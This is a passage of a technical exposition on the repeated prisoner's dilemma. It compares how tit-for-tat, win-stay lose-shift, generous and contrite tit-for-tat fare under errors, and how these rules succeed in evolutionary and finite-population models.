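The top two conditions can both hold only if δ = (T − R)/(R − S), and the bottom two only if δ = (P − S)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these values are 2/3 and 1/4, so tit-for-tat fails for every δ. The two values are equal only when T + S = R + P, as in the donation game, where both are c/b.

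Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the conditions under which tit-for-tat is a *subgame perfect* equilibrium with itself, meaning that it is a best reply after every possible history, including those that two tit-for-tat players would never produce. With R = 1 and P = 0, T must equal 1/(1 − δ) and S must equal −δ/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.9, the temptation must be exactly 10 and the sucker's payoff exactly −9.

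Tit-for-tat responds to the co-player's last move, which has no bearing on what a tit-for-tat co-player will do next. After both CC and CD, such a co-player is about to cooperate and will react to later moves in the same way. The player therefore faces the same future in both cases, yet tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD. Both moves can be best only if cooperating and defecting give the same expected payoff.

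In the donation game, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player lowers your payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever happened before. If δb is greater than c, the best reply is to cooperate always, and if it is smaller, to defect always. At δ = c/b the two effects cancel, so every sequence of moves earns the same total. AllD, for example, gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards, which equals the discounted total from getting b − c in every round. Every rule, including tit-for-tat itself, is then a best reply to tit-for-tat. Kalai and colleagues call such an equilibrium "accidental".

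A fixed error rate ε only changes the δ at which the coincidence occurs. The co-player now copies a cooperative move less reliably, so the balance point becomes c/[(1 − 2ε)b]. With b = 3, c = 1 and 1% errors, it rises from 0.333 to 0.340.

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result about deterministic rules that depend only on the co-player's past moves, however far back. If one player uses such a rule and the pair of strategies remains subgame perfect when the other player's δ varies slightly, both players must defect in every round. A rule that sustains cooperation more robustly must also depend on the player's own past moves.

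### Ties in a world without errors

Biologists usually ask the slightly different question of whether a rare new rule can spread when nearly everyone uses another. Under John Maynard Smith's definition, the common rule is *evolutionarily stable* if no new rule earns more against it than it earns against itself, and if any new rule that earns exactly as much does worse against itself than the common rule does against it.

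Without errors, tit-for-tat fails the second part. In a population of AllC and tit-for-tat players, everyone cooperates in every round, so both rules earn the same score. *Tit-for-two-tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, also ties with tit-for-tat. Every deterministic rule has such ties, because changing what it does after a history that never occurs doesn't affect its score. García and van Veelen credit Selten and Hammerstein with showing that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable rule.

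Newcomers that tie with tit-for-tat can drift into the population harmlessly, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that they can gain an outright advantage when a third rule is also present. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, illustrates the argument with suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and which mutation might keep in the population at a low level.

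Tit-for-tat retaliates against the opening defection of suspicious tit-for-tat, and the two players then take turns defecting. Tit-for-two-tats ignores that defection, so both players cooperate from the second round. When δ is 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 2.37 per round against the suspicious version and tit-for-two-tats earns 2.70. Tit-for-two-tats spreads because it does as well as tit-for-tat against every other strategy in the population. A suspicious opening has the same effect as a mistaken defection, and forgiving either one gives a higher payoff than retaliating when δ exceeds 2/3.

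The argument applies to uncooperative rules too. In a population of AllD players, suspicious tit-for-tat always defects and so earns the same as everyone else. Against a few ordinary tit-for-tat players, it earns 2.63 per round, compared with AllD's 1.4. Brembs reports that the proof by Boyd and Lorberbaum covers every deterministic rule if δ is greater than the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 with the usual payoffs. In 1994, Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended the result to rules that use chance.

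Many rules, including tit-for-tat when δ is high enough, meet the weaker standard of *neutral stability*, which requires only that no rare newcomer do better than the residents. García and van Veelen explain that this protection is limited because AllC can drift into a tit-for-tat population, and AllD can then exploit the AllC players. When δ is 0.9, AllD does better than the residents once AllC makes up more than about 44% of them. García and van Veelen report that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded in some similar way.

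### How errors break the ties

If players sometimes make the wrong move, every finite history has some chance of occurring. Two rules that respond differently to a history then earn different amounts, even if they would behave identically without errors. Boyd showed that this makes evolutionary stability possible in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). A deterministic rule can be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, which Boyd calls a "strong perfect" equilibrium. AllD has this property, and so does a modified tit-for-tat that accepts retaliation for its own mistakes.

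Errors remove the payoff ties that make every rule unstable, but they also lead to histories in which tit-for-tat prescribes a bad move. The table gives long-run average payoffs against a common rule, both for a player who uses that rule and for one who uses a different rule. In the error-free case, everyone opens with the same move as the common rule.

| Common rule | Rival | No errors: common rule, rival | 1% errors: common rule, rival |
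|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | AllC | 3, 3 | 2.25, 2.96 |
| AllD | Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 1.03, 1.02 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | AllC | 3, 3 | 2.95, 1.52 |

Errors help AllD slightly relative to tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat responds to an accidental cooperation by cooperating in the next round, and AllD exploits that. In a tit-for-tat population, errors also break the tie between tit-for-tat and AllC in AllC's favour, because an AllC player who defects by accident suffers only one round of retaliation before cooperation resumes.

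The gap is much smaller in short games. With 1% errors and an expected length of ten rounds, AllC earns 2.97 per round against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns 2.91 against itself. If about 6% of the population used AllD, tit-for-tat's better defence against those players would make up the difference. A strategy can therefore fail the stability test even when its rival's advantage in an otherwise uniform population is small enough for a few defectors to cancel.

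Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give a test for whether a rule is stable. For each possible outcome of the last round, they compare cooperating with defecting against a player who uses the rule. The rule passes if the move it prescribes is always strictly better when mistakes are rare enough. Tit-for-tat fails, they say, because the best move after CD is to cooperate, which leads back to CC, while tit-for-tat defects. This is correct for the long games they mostly consider, but when δ is below 2/3, defecting after CD is better, and tit-for-tat fails after CC instead.

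A rule can pass this test and still earn a poor payoff against itself. Grim also passes in long enough games, though it earns only about 1 against itself in an endless game with rare errors. Errors also don't remove every tie. Boerlijst and colleagues note that if the game never ends and players care only about long-run averages, two rules that differ only in their first few hundred moves earn exactly the same. Strict stability is therefore impossible in that case, with or without errors.

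Mistakes can also stabilise cooperation among conditional cooperators in other models. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that some conditionally cooperative rules become *asymptotically stable*, so that a population returns to them after a small disturbance, if the benefit-to-cost ratio is neither too low nor too high. Choi and Huhh (2021) show that in a public goods game with larger groups, conditional cooperators are at best neutrally stable without mistakes, and that mistakes can make all of them evolutionarily stable, even though the same mistakes cut cooperation short.

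### Fudenberg and Maskin on win-stay, lose-shift

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) showed that win-stay, lose-shift, a cooperative rule, is evolutionarily stable when mistakes are rare and the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The rule recovers quickly from mistaken defections, and errors also protect it from AllC, as the table above shows. Once a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an AllC player and earns T, it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs.

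Its weak point is a deliberate defection. Defecting against a cooperating win-stay, lose-shift player earns T, and mutual defection follows before cooperation returns. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for this not to pay as

T + δP < (1 + δ)R.

With Fudenberg and Maskin's payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if δ exceeds 1/2. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so win-stay, lose-shift is not stable there either. At a 1% error rate in an endless game, AllD averages about 2.99 against win-stay, lose-shift, slightly more than the 2.95 that win-stay, lose-shift earns against itself.

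Fudenberg and Maskin argue that if mistakes are rare and players are patient, any evolutionarily stable rule in the prisoner's dilemma must be almost fully cooperative, which seems to contradict Boyd's result about AllD. Bernergård notes that their result concerns rules of finite complexity. Maskin illustrates the reasoning with a rule that cooperates and defects in alternate rounds, in step with its co-player, and defects forever once either player breaks the pattern. No newcomer can do better against this rule without mistakes, but when mistakes happen, a newcomer can follow the pattern until an accident breaks it and then cooperate once as a signal. If the co-player also cooperates, the two cooperate from then on; otherwise the newcomer defects.

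A similar newcomer could enter a population of AllD players and wait for someone to cooperate by mistake before sending the signal. Under the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, a newcomer loses one point by signalling to an AllD player, while signalling to another newcomer starts a run of cooperation worth 2 points per round. Ignoring later mistakes, newcomers earn more than the AllD players if they make up more than about 5.6% of the population when δ is 0.9, or 0.5% when δ is 0.99.

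The share newcomers need in order to spread shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1, but for any δ below 1 a small enough group fails. AllD is therefore stable in Boyd's sense, which allows newcomers to be arbitrarily rare. In Fudenberg and Maskin's 1990 model, players compare long-run averages, so the one-point loss from signalling does not change the average and even the smallest group can spread.

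## What the assigned value does to predictions about populations

In an endless game, rare errors lower tit-for-tat's payoff against itself from 3 to 2.25 but hardly change what it earns against AllC or AllD. Imhof and colleagues give formulas for all these payoffs that omit only terms in ε² and smaller. The table applies them to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell gives the result for error-free play, with tit-for-tat (TFT) opening with cooperation, and then the result for a 1% error rate.

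| Payoff to the row rule | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3 / 2.99 | 0 / 0.04 | 3 / 2.96 |
| AllD | 5 / 4.94 | 1 / 1.03 | 1 / 1.07 |
| TFT | 3 / 3.01 | 1 / 1.02 | 3 / 2.25 |

Eight of the nine entries change by 0.07 or less, and the ninth falls by 0.75. The ninth entry strongly affects how tit-for-tat fares against AllC but has little effect on how it fares against AllD.

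### AllC in a tit-for-tat population

Without errors, AllC ties with tit-for-tat, so it can spread only by drift (chance differences in who reproduces). In an endless game, AllD cannot gain an advantage until AllC makes up more than half the population. Even a few AllD players hold AllC back, because AllC earns 0 against them while tit-for-tat earns 1.

With 1% errors, AllC earns 2.96 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns 2.25 against itself, so selection favours AllC from the start. Under the replicator dynamics, AllC grows from 1% of the population to more than half in 21 generations. AllD players now protect tit-for-tat much less, since they would have to make up about 42% of the population before tit-for-tat earned as much as a rare AllC player.

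AllC does not quite eliminate tit-for-tat. When an AllC player defects by accident, a tit-for-tat co-player retaliates once and earns 5 on that move, so tit-for-tat does slightly better than AllC when tit-for-tat is rare. If no other rule appeared, the population would settle at about 3% tit-for-tat. But AllD earns 4.94 against AllC and can start to spread once AllC reaches about 43%.

### Tit-for-tat in an AllD population

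A tit-for-tat player surrounded by AllD players earns 1.02, slightly less than the 1.03 they earn from one another, so it needs other tit-for-tat players to make up the loss. The share x at which the two rules earn the same satisfies

2.25x + 1.02(1 − x) = 1.07x + 1.03(1 − x), which gives x = 0.0084.

Tit-for-tat therefore spreads once it makes up about 0.8% of the population. If its payoff against itself were 3 instead of 2.25 and the other payoffs stayed the same, it would need about 0.5%. The difference is small because both values are well above the payoff for mutual defection. The required share falls in proportion to the error rate, and in an endless game without errors, any group of two or more tit-for-tat players has an advantage.

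The assigned value matters far more when mutual defection pays nearly as well as mutual cooperation. If T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2.5 and 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and 2R still exceeds T + S, but the average of the four payoffs is 2.375, which is less than P.

| Payoff to the row rule | against AllD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|
| AllD | 2.5 / 2.49 | 2.5 / 2.505 |
| TFT | 2.5 / 2.465 | 3 / 2.375 |

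Without errors, each rule is a best reply to itself, and tit-for-tat gains from any encounter with another tit-for-tat player. With 1% errors, AllD earns more than tit-for-tat against both rules, so tit-for-tat's share of the population shrinks whatever its size. Making errors rarer does not help, because tit-for-tat's payoff against itself (the bottom right-hand entry) stays at 2.375. Two tit-for-tat players spend half their time alternating between cooperation and defection, which averages only 2 a round with these payoffs.

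This conclusion also depends on the two kinds of error being equally common. If mistaken cooperation is more than twice as common as mistaken defection, tit-for-tat's payoff against itself rises above 2.5. If errors are also rare enough, tit-for-tat is again a better reply to itself than AllD is.

In the donation game, AllD cannot dominate tit-for-tat when errors are rare and equally likely in both directions, because tit-for-tat then earns (b − c)/2 against itself, while mutual defection pays 0.

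### Finite populations with rare mutation

Imhof and colleagues used the noisy payoffs in a model of a finite population. Each player meets all the others, and its fitness is a constant plus its average payoff. At each step, one player is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. Occasionally the offspring is a mutant with a different rule. They let mutation become very rare and then let the population become very large. In this limit, a rule wins if the population spends almost all its time using it.

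In the donation game with only AllD and tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat wins whenever b exceeds c. Once AllC is also available, AllD wins. The reason lies in how hard each rule is to displace:

- To displace AllD, tit-for-tat must first reach the share at which it gains an advantage, and selection works against it until then. In a large population that share represents many players, so the chance that one mutant's descendants get there falls exponentially with population size.
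- To displace tit-for-tat directly, AllD has to overcome a much larger disadvantage, which is why tit-for-tat wins when these are the only two rules.
- AllC has an advantage in a tit-for-tat population from the first mutant onwards, and AllD has one in an AllC population. Both changes remain reasonably likely however large the population is.

The population therefore rarely leaves AllD but often leaves tit-for-tat. If tit-for-tat earned the full cooperative payoff against itself, AllC would have no advantage over it. A single AllC mutant would then take over a population of N tit-for-tat players with probability 1/N, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

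The same three authors had reached a very different result two years earlier in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005). Their population also cycled from AllD to tit-for-tat to AllC and back, but it could spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat. They describe the 2007 model as similar in approach, with endless play and errors as the new features. Because the model added both, the comparison does not isolate the effect of errors, but the advantage that errors give AllC over tit-for-tat would shift the result in the direction observed.

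### Adding win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) restores cooperation soon after a mistake. When it competes with AllC, AllD and tit-for-tat, WSLS wins if b/c is greater than 2 and AllD wins if b/c is less than 2, for any strength of selection. Without tit-for-tat, WSLS needs b/c to be greater than 3 to win when selection is weak, and greater than about 3.6 when it is strong.

Tit-for-tat never wins when all four rules are present, but it lowers the benefit WSLS needs to win. WSLS earns b − c against itself, while AllD earns b/2 against WSLS, which cooperates with AllD in every other round. AllD therefore cannot invade WSLS if b is greater than 2c. This condition is enough for WSLS to win when tit-for-tat is present to displace AllD. Without tit-for-tat, WSLS must displace AllD itself, which requires a higher benefit. Imhof and colleagues conclude that tit-for-tat helps cooperation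 evolve but is not the rule on which the population settles.

For general payoffs, the condition b > 2c becomes R > (T + P)/2. The usual values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 do not meet it, because both sides equal 3.

The paper also calculates long-run shares for a population of 10,000 with c = 1, then repeats the calculation with generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which forgives some defections. In the table, q is the probability that GTFT cooperates after a defection. The table omits AllC because its share never exceeds 0.1%.

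| Rules added | b | AllD | TFT | WSLS | GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% | – |
| none | 2 | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% | – |
| none | 2.5 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96.5% | – |
| GTFT, q = 1/10 | 1.5 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| GTFT, q = 1/10 | 2 | 30.3% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 67.4% |
| GTFT, q = 1/10 | 2.5 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 2.1% |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 1.5 | 94.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
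| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 2 | 45.7% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 48.8% |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 2.5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 92.9% | 5.1% |
| GTFT, q = 1/2 | 1.5 | 97.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| GTFT, q = 1/2 | 2 | 89.1% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| GTFT, q = 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.1% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

At b = 3, WSLS makes up essentially the whole population in every version. Tit-for-tat never reaches 2% of the population, even at the low benefits where WSLS fails.

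GTFT with q = 1/10 makes up more than 60% of the population at b = 1.5 and at b = 2. It differs from tit-for-tat only in forgiving one defection in ten, but its payoff against itself stays close to b − c when errors are rare. More forgiveness doesn't always help, because AllD earns about bq against GTFT, and GTFT can resist AllD only if bq is less than b − c. The two amounts are equal when q = 1/3 and b = 1.5, and when q = 1/2 and b = 2, and in both cases AllD makes up about 90% of the population or more.

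### A population of 100

The 2007 results apply to very large populations, where a lone tit-for-tat mutant has almost no chance against AllD. Baek and colleagues used a similar model with 100 players and the four deterministic reactive rules: AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the co-player's last move. They set b to 1, c to 0.6 and the error rate to 1%, and added c to every payoff to avoid negative values. Tit-for-tat then earns about 0.6 against AllD and 0.8 against itself, compared with 1 for error-free cooperation.

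A single tit-for-tat mutant takes over an AllD population with probability 0.013, only slightly above the 0.01 expected if payoffs had no effect. AllC takes over from tit-for-tat with probability 0.017, and AllD takes over from AllC with probability 0.053. In the long run the population uses AllD 61.9% of the time, tit-for-tat 27.3%, anti-tit-for-tat 6.6% and AllC 4.1%.

Baek and colleagues attribute AllD's lead to the number of mutants each step requires. They say tit-for-tat needs two players to gain an advantage in an AllD population, but AllC needs only one to gain an advantage over tit-for-tat, and AllD only one over AllC. The figure of two leaves out tit-for-tat's small losses from errors. At their error rate, tit-for-tat needs five players out of 100. When selection is as weak as in this example, one player can easily become five by chance. In a population of 10,000, tit-for-tat would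 need about 300, which helps to explain why it does so much worse in the 2007 model.

Applying the same method to just three strategies, AllC, AllD and tit-for-tat, shows how much the prediction depends on errors. The error-free column assumes that tit-for-tat opens with cooperation.

| | No errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Time at AllD | 37% | 55% |
| Time at TFT | 54% | 35% |
| Time at AllC | 9% | 10% |
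| Share of moves that are cooperative | 63% | 28% |

Adding rare errors to the model changes the most common rule from tit-for-tat to AllD. Nearly all of this shift comes from the change in tit-for-tat's payoff against itself, since errors this rare barely affect the other payoffs.

Cooperation falls more than the change in the rules' shares would suggest. The population uses tit-for-tat less often, and when it does, only half the moves are cooperative. A modeller who took the shares from the noisy model but counted tit-for-tat players as fully cooperative would report 45% cooperation instead of 28%.

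Baek and colleagues also derived an exact result for very weak selection. Each of the four rules then has a share close to a quarter, differing from it in proportion to a coefficient that is c(1 − 2ε) for AllD, 0 for tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat, and −c(1 − 2ε) for AllC. AllD is therefore the most common rule at every value of the cost c.

That result also depends on tit-for-tat's payoff against itself. If every rule that can open with cooperation does so and nobody errs, tit-for-tat earns 1 against itself instead of the (1 + c)/2 it earns under very rare errors. The other payoffs are the same in both cases. The coefficients become 3(1 − c)/8 for tit-for-tat and (9c − 1)/8 for AllD, so tit-for-tat is the most common rule whenever c is below 1/3. With c = 0.2, for example, the coefficients are 0.3 for tit-for-tat and 0.1 for AllD, compared with 0 and 0.2 under very rare errors.

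A wider choice of rules makes tit-for-tat's payoff less important. When Baek and colleagues allowed all 16 deterministic memory-one rules, WSLS was the most common at c = 0.2, accounting for 26.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for AllD and 4.7% for tit-for-tat. At c = 0.6, AllD accounted for 26.6%, grim for 21.6%, WSLS for 7.8% and tit-for-tat for 6.6%.

### Eight rules on a network

Errors have an even sharper effect in the network model of Sun and colleagues, whose players tend to imitate neighbours who do well. The authors assume weak selection and rare mutation, and ask how large b/c must be for more than half of all moves in the long run to be cooperative. The answer depends on two numbers:

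(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

Here τ depends on the network and equals the threshold for a game played only once. The indicator L depends on the rules, the continuation probability and the error rate. When L is greater than 1, a smaller L means that repetition helps cooperation more. If L is infinite, the threshold is τ.

For the eight deterministic reactive rules in an endless game, L rises from 5 to infinity once errors are possible. On a network with τ = 10, this raises the b/c threshold for cooperation from 3.4 to 10. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the threshold without errors is close to L, so cooperation needs b to be more than five times c, but with errors no benefit is large enough.

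Each of the eight rules opens with either C or D, and several pairs change value when errors become possible:

| Pair | Payoffs without errors | Payoffs with very rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two TFT players who open with C | b − c each | (b − c)/2 each |
| Two TFT players who open with D | 0 each | (b − c)/2 each |
| Anti-TFT opening with C against anti-TFT opening with D | −c and b | (b − c)/2 each |

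In the last pair, the player who opens with C sees a defection and so cooperates again, while the other sees cooperation and so defects again. Without errors, the defector exploits the cooperator forever. With errors, they occasionally swap roles.

A short calculation for a large, well-mixed population shows which of these changes matter. Cooperation benefits to the extent that self-cooperating rules earn more against their own kind than other rules do. The total gain is (b − c) Σ (sᵢ − 1/2)², where sᵢ is how often rule i cooperates with itself and the sum covers all eight rules. Without errors, six of the rules always or never cooperate with themselves, so each adds 1/4 to the sum. The two versions of anti-tit-for-tat cooperate with themselves half the time and add nothing, so the sum is 1.5.

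Cooperation loses out when different rules meet, chiefly because AllD and anti-tit-for-tat exploit AllC. On the same scale this loss is b + c, with or without errors. Cooperation therefore prevails if

1.5(b − c) > b + c, which gives b > 5c.

With very rare errors, both versions of tit-for-tat also cooperate with themselves half the time. Only the four AllC and AllD rules still contribute, so the sum falls to 1. The condition becomes b − c > b + c, which is false for any positive c. More frequent errors reduce both sides by the same factor, (1 − 2ε)², so the condition still fails.

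The change in the anti-tit-for-tat pair moves payoff from one version of the rule to the other. This does not affect the threshold, because both versions cooperate with themselves equally often, but it does change how common each version is. A modeller who corrected only tit-for-tat's payoff would therefore get the threshold right but miscalculate each version's share of the population.

L jumps in this way only in an endless game, but repetition can help even in a game that isn't especially long. Sun and colleagues find that L for these rules is lowest when δ is about 0.9.

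Other sets of rules respond to errors less abruptly. For deterministic memory-one rules, L is about 2.2 without errors. It stays positive at low error rates and becomes negative at higher ones, meaning repetition then works against cooperation. When rules can use any probabilities, L rises steadily with the error rate.

### When mutation is common

These finite-population results all assume mutation is so rare that everyone nearly always uses the same rule. Nowak finds that this assumption can produce the pessimistic predictions. With 100 players and one mutation per 10,000 updates, populations using memory-one rules stay at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas, including most donation games. With 1,000 players and one mutation per 100 updates, they reach the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he studied.

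In the larger population, frequent mutation produces more of the tit-for-tat-like rules that invade AllD in small groups. It also preserves a mixture of cooperative rules, which slows the drift towards AllC. In donation games with 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spends nearly all its time cooperating when the mutation rate is between 0.5% and 5%. At rates below 0.01%, it spends more time defecting than cooperating, and above 5% mutation overwhelms selection.

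The cooperative result requires rules with intermediate probabilities. Nowak restricted each probability to 0.0001 or 0.9999, which gives slightly noisy versions of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules. Under this restriction, populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation no longer reached the maximum payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. The restricted set still includes near-copies of tit-for-tat and WSLS, but it excludes moderately forgiving rules such as GTFT with q = 1/10.

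## Rules that recover from errors and so have a stable payoff

Tit-for-tat's payoff against itself is hard to determine because nothing in the rule ends a run of retaliation. Some closely related rules do end it, and with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they earn close to 3 against themselves whenever errors are rare, whichever convention a modeller uses.

### Why recovery fixes the payoff

Suppose that one mistaken defection costs each player an average of L points before the pair returns to mutual cooperation. If each player defects by mistake at a rate a, the average payoff per round is about

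R − 2aL.

If L stays the same as errors become rarer, the payoff approaches R. For tit-for-tat, L grows instead, because retaliation lasts until the next mistake.

The formula does not include the rate of mistaken cooperation because a player can cooperate by mistake only when it intends to defect. Players intend to defect only during a recovery, and recoveries take up a small share of the rounds.

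The rule must also return to cooperation after less common accidents, such as two mistakes in the same round. For example, two players using the rule (1, 1, 1, 0) recover from any single mistake, but they leave mutual defection only if one of them cooperates by mistake. If players never cooperate by mistake, the rule's long-run payoff against itself is 1. Against themselves, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) all return to cooperation from every outcome without another error, so their opening moves don't affect their long-run payoffs.

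### One mistaken defection, round by round

In the table, the first player defects by mistake in round 2 and no further errors occur.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | GTFT (one possible course) | Contrite tit-for-tat | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| 2 | DC | DC | DC | DC |
| 3 | CD | CD | CD | DD |
| 4 | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| 5 | CD | CC | CC | CC |

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) forgives a defection with probability q. Boerlijst and colleagues credit it to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. With q = 1/3, the second player retaliates in round 3 with probability 2/3. If it does, the first player retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on. One mistake leads to an average of three unequal rounds, including the round with the mistake. Each costs a player half a point on average, so L is 1.5.

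Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, reaches the same result without chance. It gives each player a *standing*, which is either good or bad:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects stays in good standing only if it was already in good standing and the other player was not.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

A player using this rule cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing. In round 2 the first player loses its good standing. In round 3 it cooperates, while the second player retaliates and keeps its own good standing because the retaliation was justified. Both are then in good standing and cooperate from round 4. Each player earns 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, so L is 1.

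WSLS recovers just as quickly, but both players defect in round 3, which raises L to 2.5.

The next table gives the long-run average payoff of each rule against itself with an error rate of 1%. The first column assumes that mistaken defection and mistaken cooperation are equally likely. The last column assumes that players always make the move they intend but misread C and D equally often.

| Rule | Wrong moves of both kinds | Only mistaken defections | Misreadings of both kinds |
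|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.98 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.25 |
| WSLS | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Ruling out mistaken cooperation has almost no effect on any of these rules except tit-for-tat.

### How much generosity is safe

A more generous player recovers from mistakes sooner but is easier to exploit. If a co-player defects once against GTFT and then goes back to cooperating, it gains T − R in the first round. In the next round it loses R − S if GTFT retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if

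T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S).

A co-player who always defects earns T when GTFT forgives and P when it doesn't, and this average must not exceed R. The greatest safe generosity is the smaller of the two limits that result:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection, it cooperates with a probability equal to the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the probability is 1/3. In the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, both equal 1 − c/b.

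These two tests are enough for an endless game without errors. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a player reacts only to the co-player's last n moves, the co-player has a best reply that is deterministic and depends only on the co-player's own last n moves. When n is 1, the only such replies that include any defection are to always defect or to alternate between defecting and cooperating.

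GTFT must be less generous to deter defection if the game may end before it can retaliate. In the donation game, *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* gives the payoff of AllD against GTFT as (1 − δ + δq)b. This is at most b − c only if q is at most 1 − c/(δb). With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit on q falls from 1/3 in an endless game to about 0.26 when δ is 0.9. It reaches zero when δ is 2/3, where even tit-for-tat only just deters a defection.

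If GTFT forgives too rarely, errors lower its payoff substantially, as they do for tit-for-tat. With any fixed probability q > 0 of forgiving a defection, its payoff approaches 3 as the error rate approaches zero, but the payoff is close to 3 only if q is large compared with the error rate. With 1% errors, GTFT earns 2.91 against itself if it forgives one defection in ten, and 2.55 if it forgives one in a hundred.

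### What each rule gives up

With q = 1/3 and 1% errors, the payoffs of unconditional cooperators (AllC) against GTFT and of GTFT against itself differ by only about 0.0001, so AllC can drift into the population. Leaving errors aside, unconditional defectors (AllD) can do better than the residents once AllC makes up more than a quarter of them. Lowering q makes it harder for AllD to gain an advantage but easier for AllC. When q is 1/10, AllC earns 2.96 against GTFT while GTFT earns 2.91 against itself, so selection favours AllC.

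**WSLS and defectors.** AllD exploits WSLS every second round and averages 3, as much as two cooperators earn. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a more cautious version, *prudent Pavlov* (Pavlov is another name for WSLS), which cooperates again only after two rounds of mutual defection. AllD can exploit this version only every third round, for an average of 2.33, but two players using it need an extra round of mutual defection to recover from each mistake.

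Contrite tit-for-tat works only if the players agree about who is at fault. Suppose one player misreads a cooperative move as a defection. It retaliates in the next round and considers itself justified, but the other player sees the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. The first player then takes that retaliation for a new offence. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two keep taking turns defecting, so each averages (T + S)/2, or 2.5.

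If misreadings are the only errors, contrite tit-for-tat is identical to tit-for-tat. A player who always makes the move it intends never has reason to think itself in bad standing. It therefore regards any defection it sees as unprovoked and retaliates, and it cooperates whenever it sees cooperation, so both rules earn 2.25 in the last column of the table. WSLS and prudent Pavlov do recover from misreadings.

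Contrite tit-for-tat does better against AllD than GTFT and WSLS do. A player who always defects stays in bad standing, so contrite tit-for-tat keeps defecting against it. Boerlijst and colleagues note that contrite tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors as easily as tit-for-tat can, while GTFT and WSLS need another rule to make the population more cooperative first.

Standing also requires players to remember who started a run of alternating defections, because only that player is in bad standing. A player who remembers only a fixed number of rounds may have forgotten who it was. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, show that four internal states are enough to track both players' standings, which no fixed-length record of past moves can do.

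### Two verdicts on win-stay, lose-shift

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) outperformed tit-for-tat, and suggested that cooperation in nature may often be based on WSLS. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) concluded that WSLS was not robust. Both studies allowed for errors, but they tested the rule against different opponents.

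The payoffs below, for an endless game with very rare and equally likely errors, show how much this matters.

| Opponent | WSLS earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | 4 | 3 |
| WSLS | 3 | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| AllD | 0.5 | 1 |

WSLS does at least as well as tit-for-tat against every opponent in the table except AllD. It scores 4 against AllC because its own mistakes set off long runs of defection.

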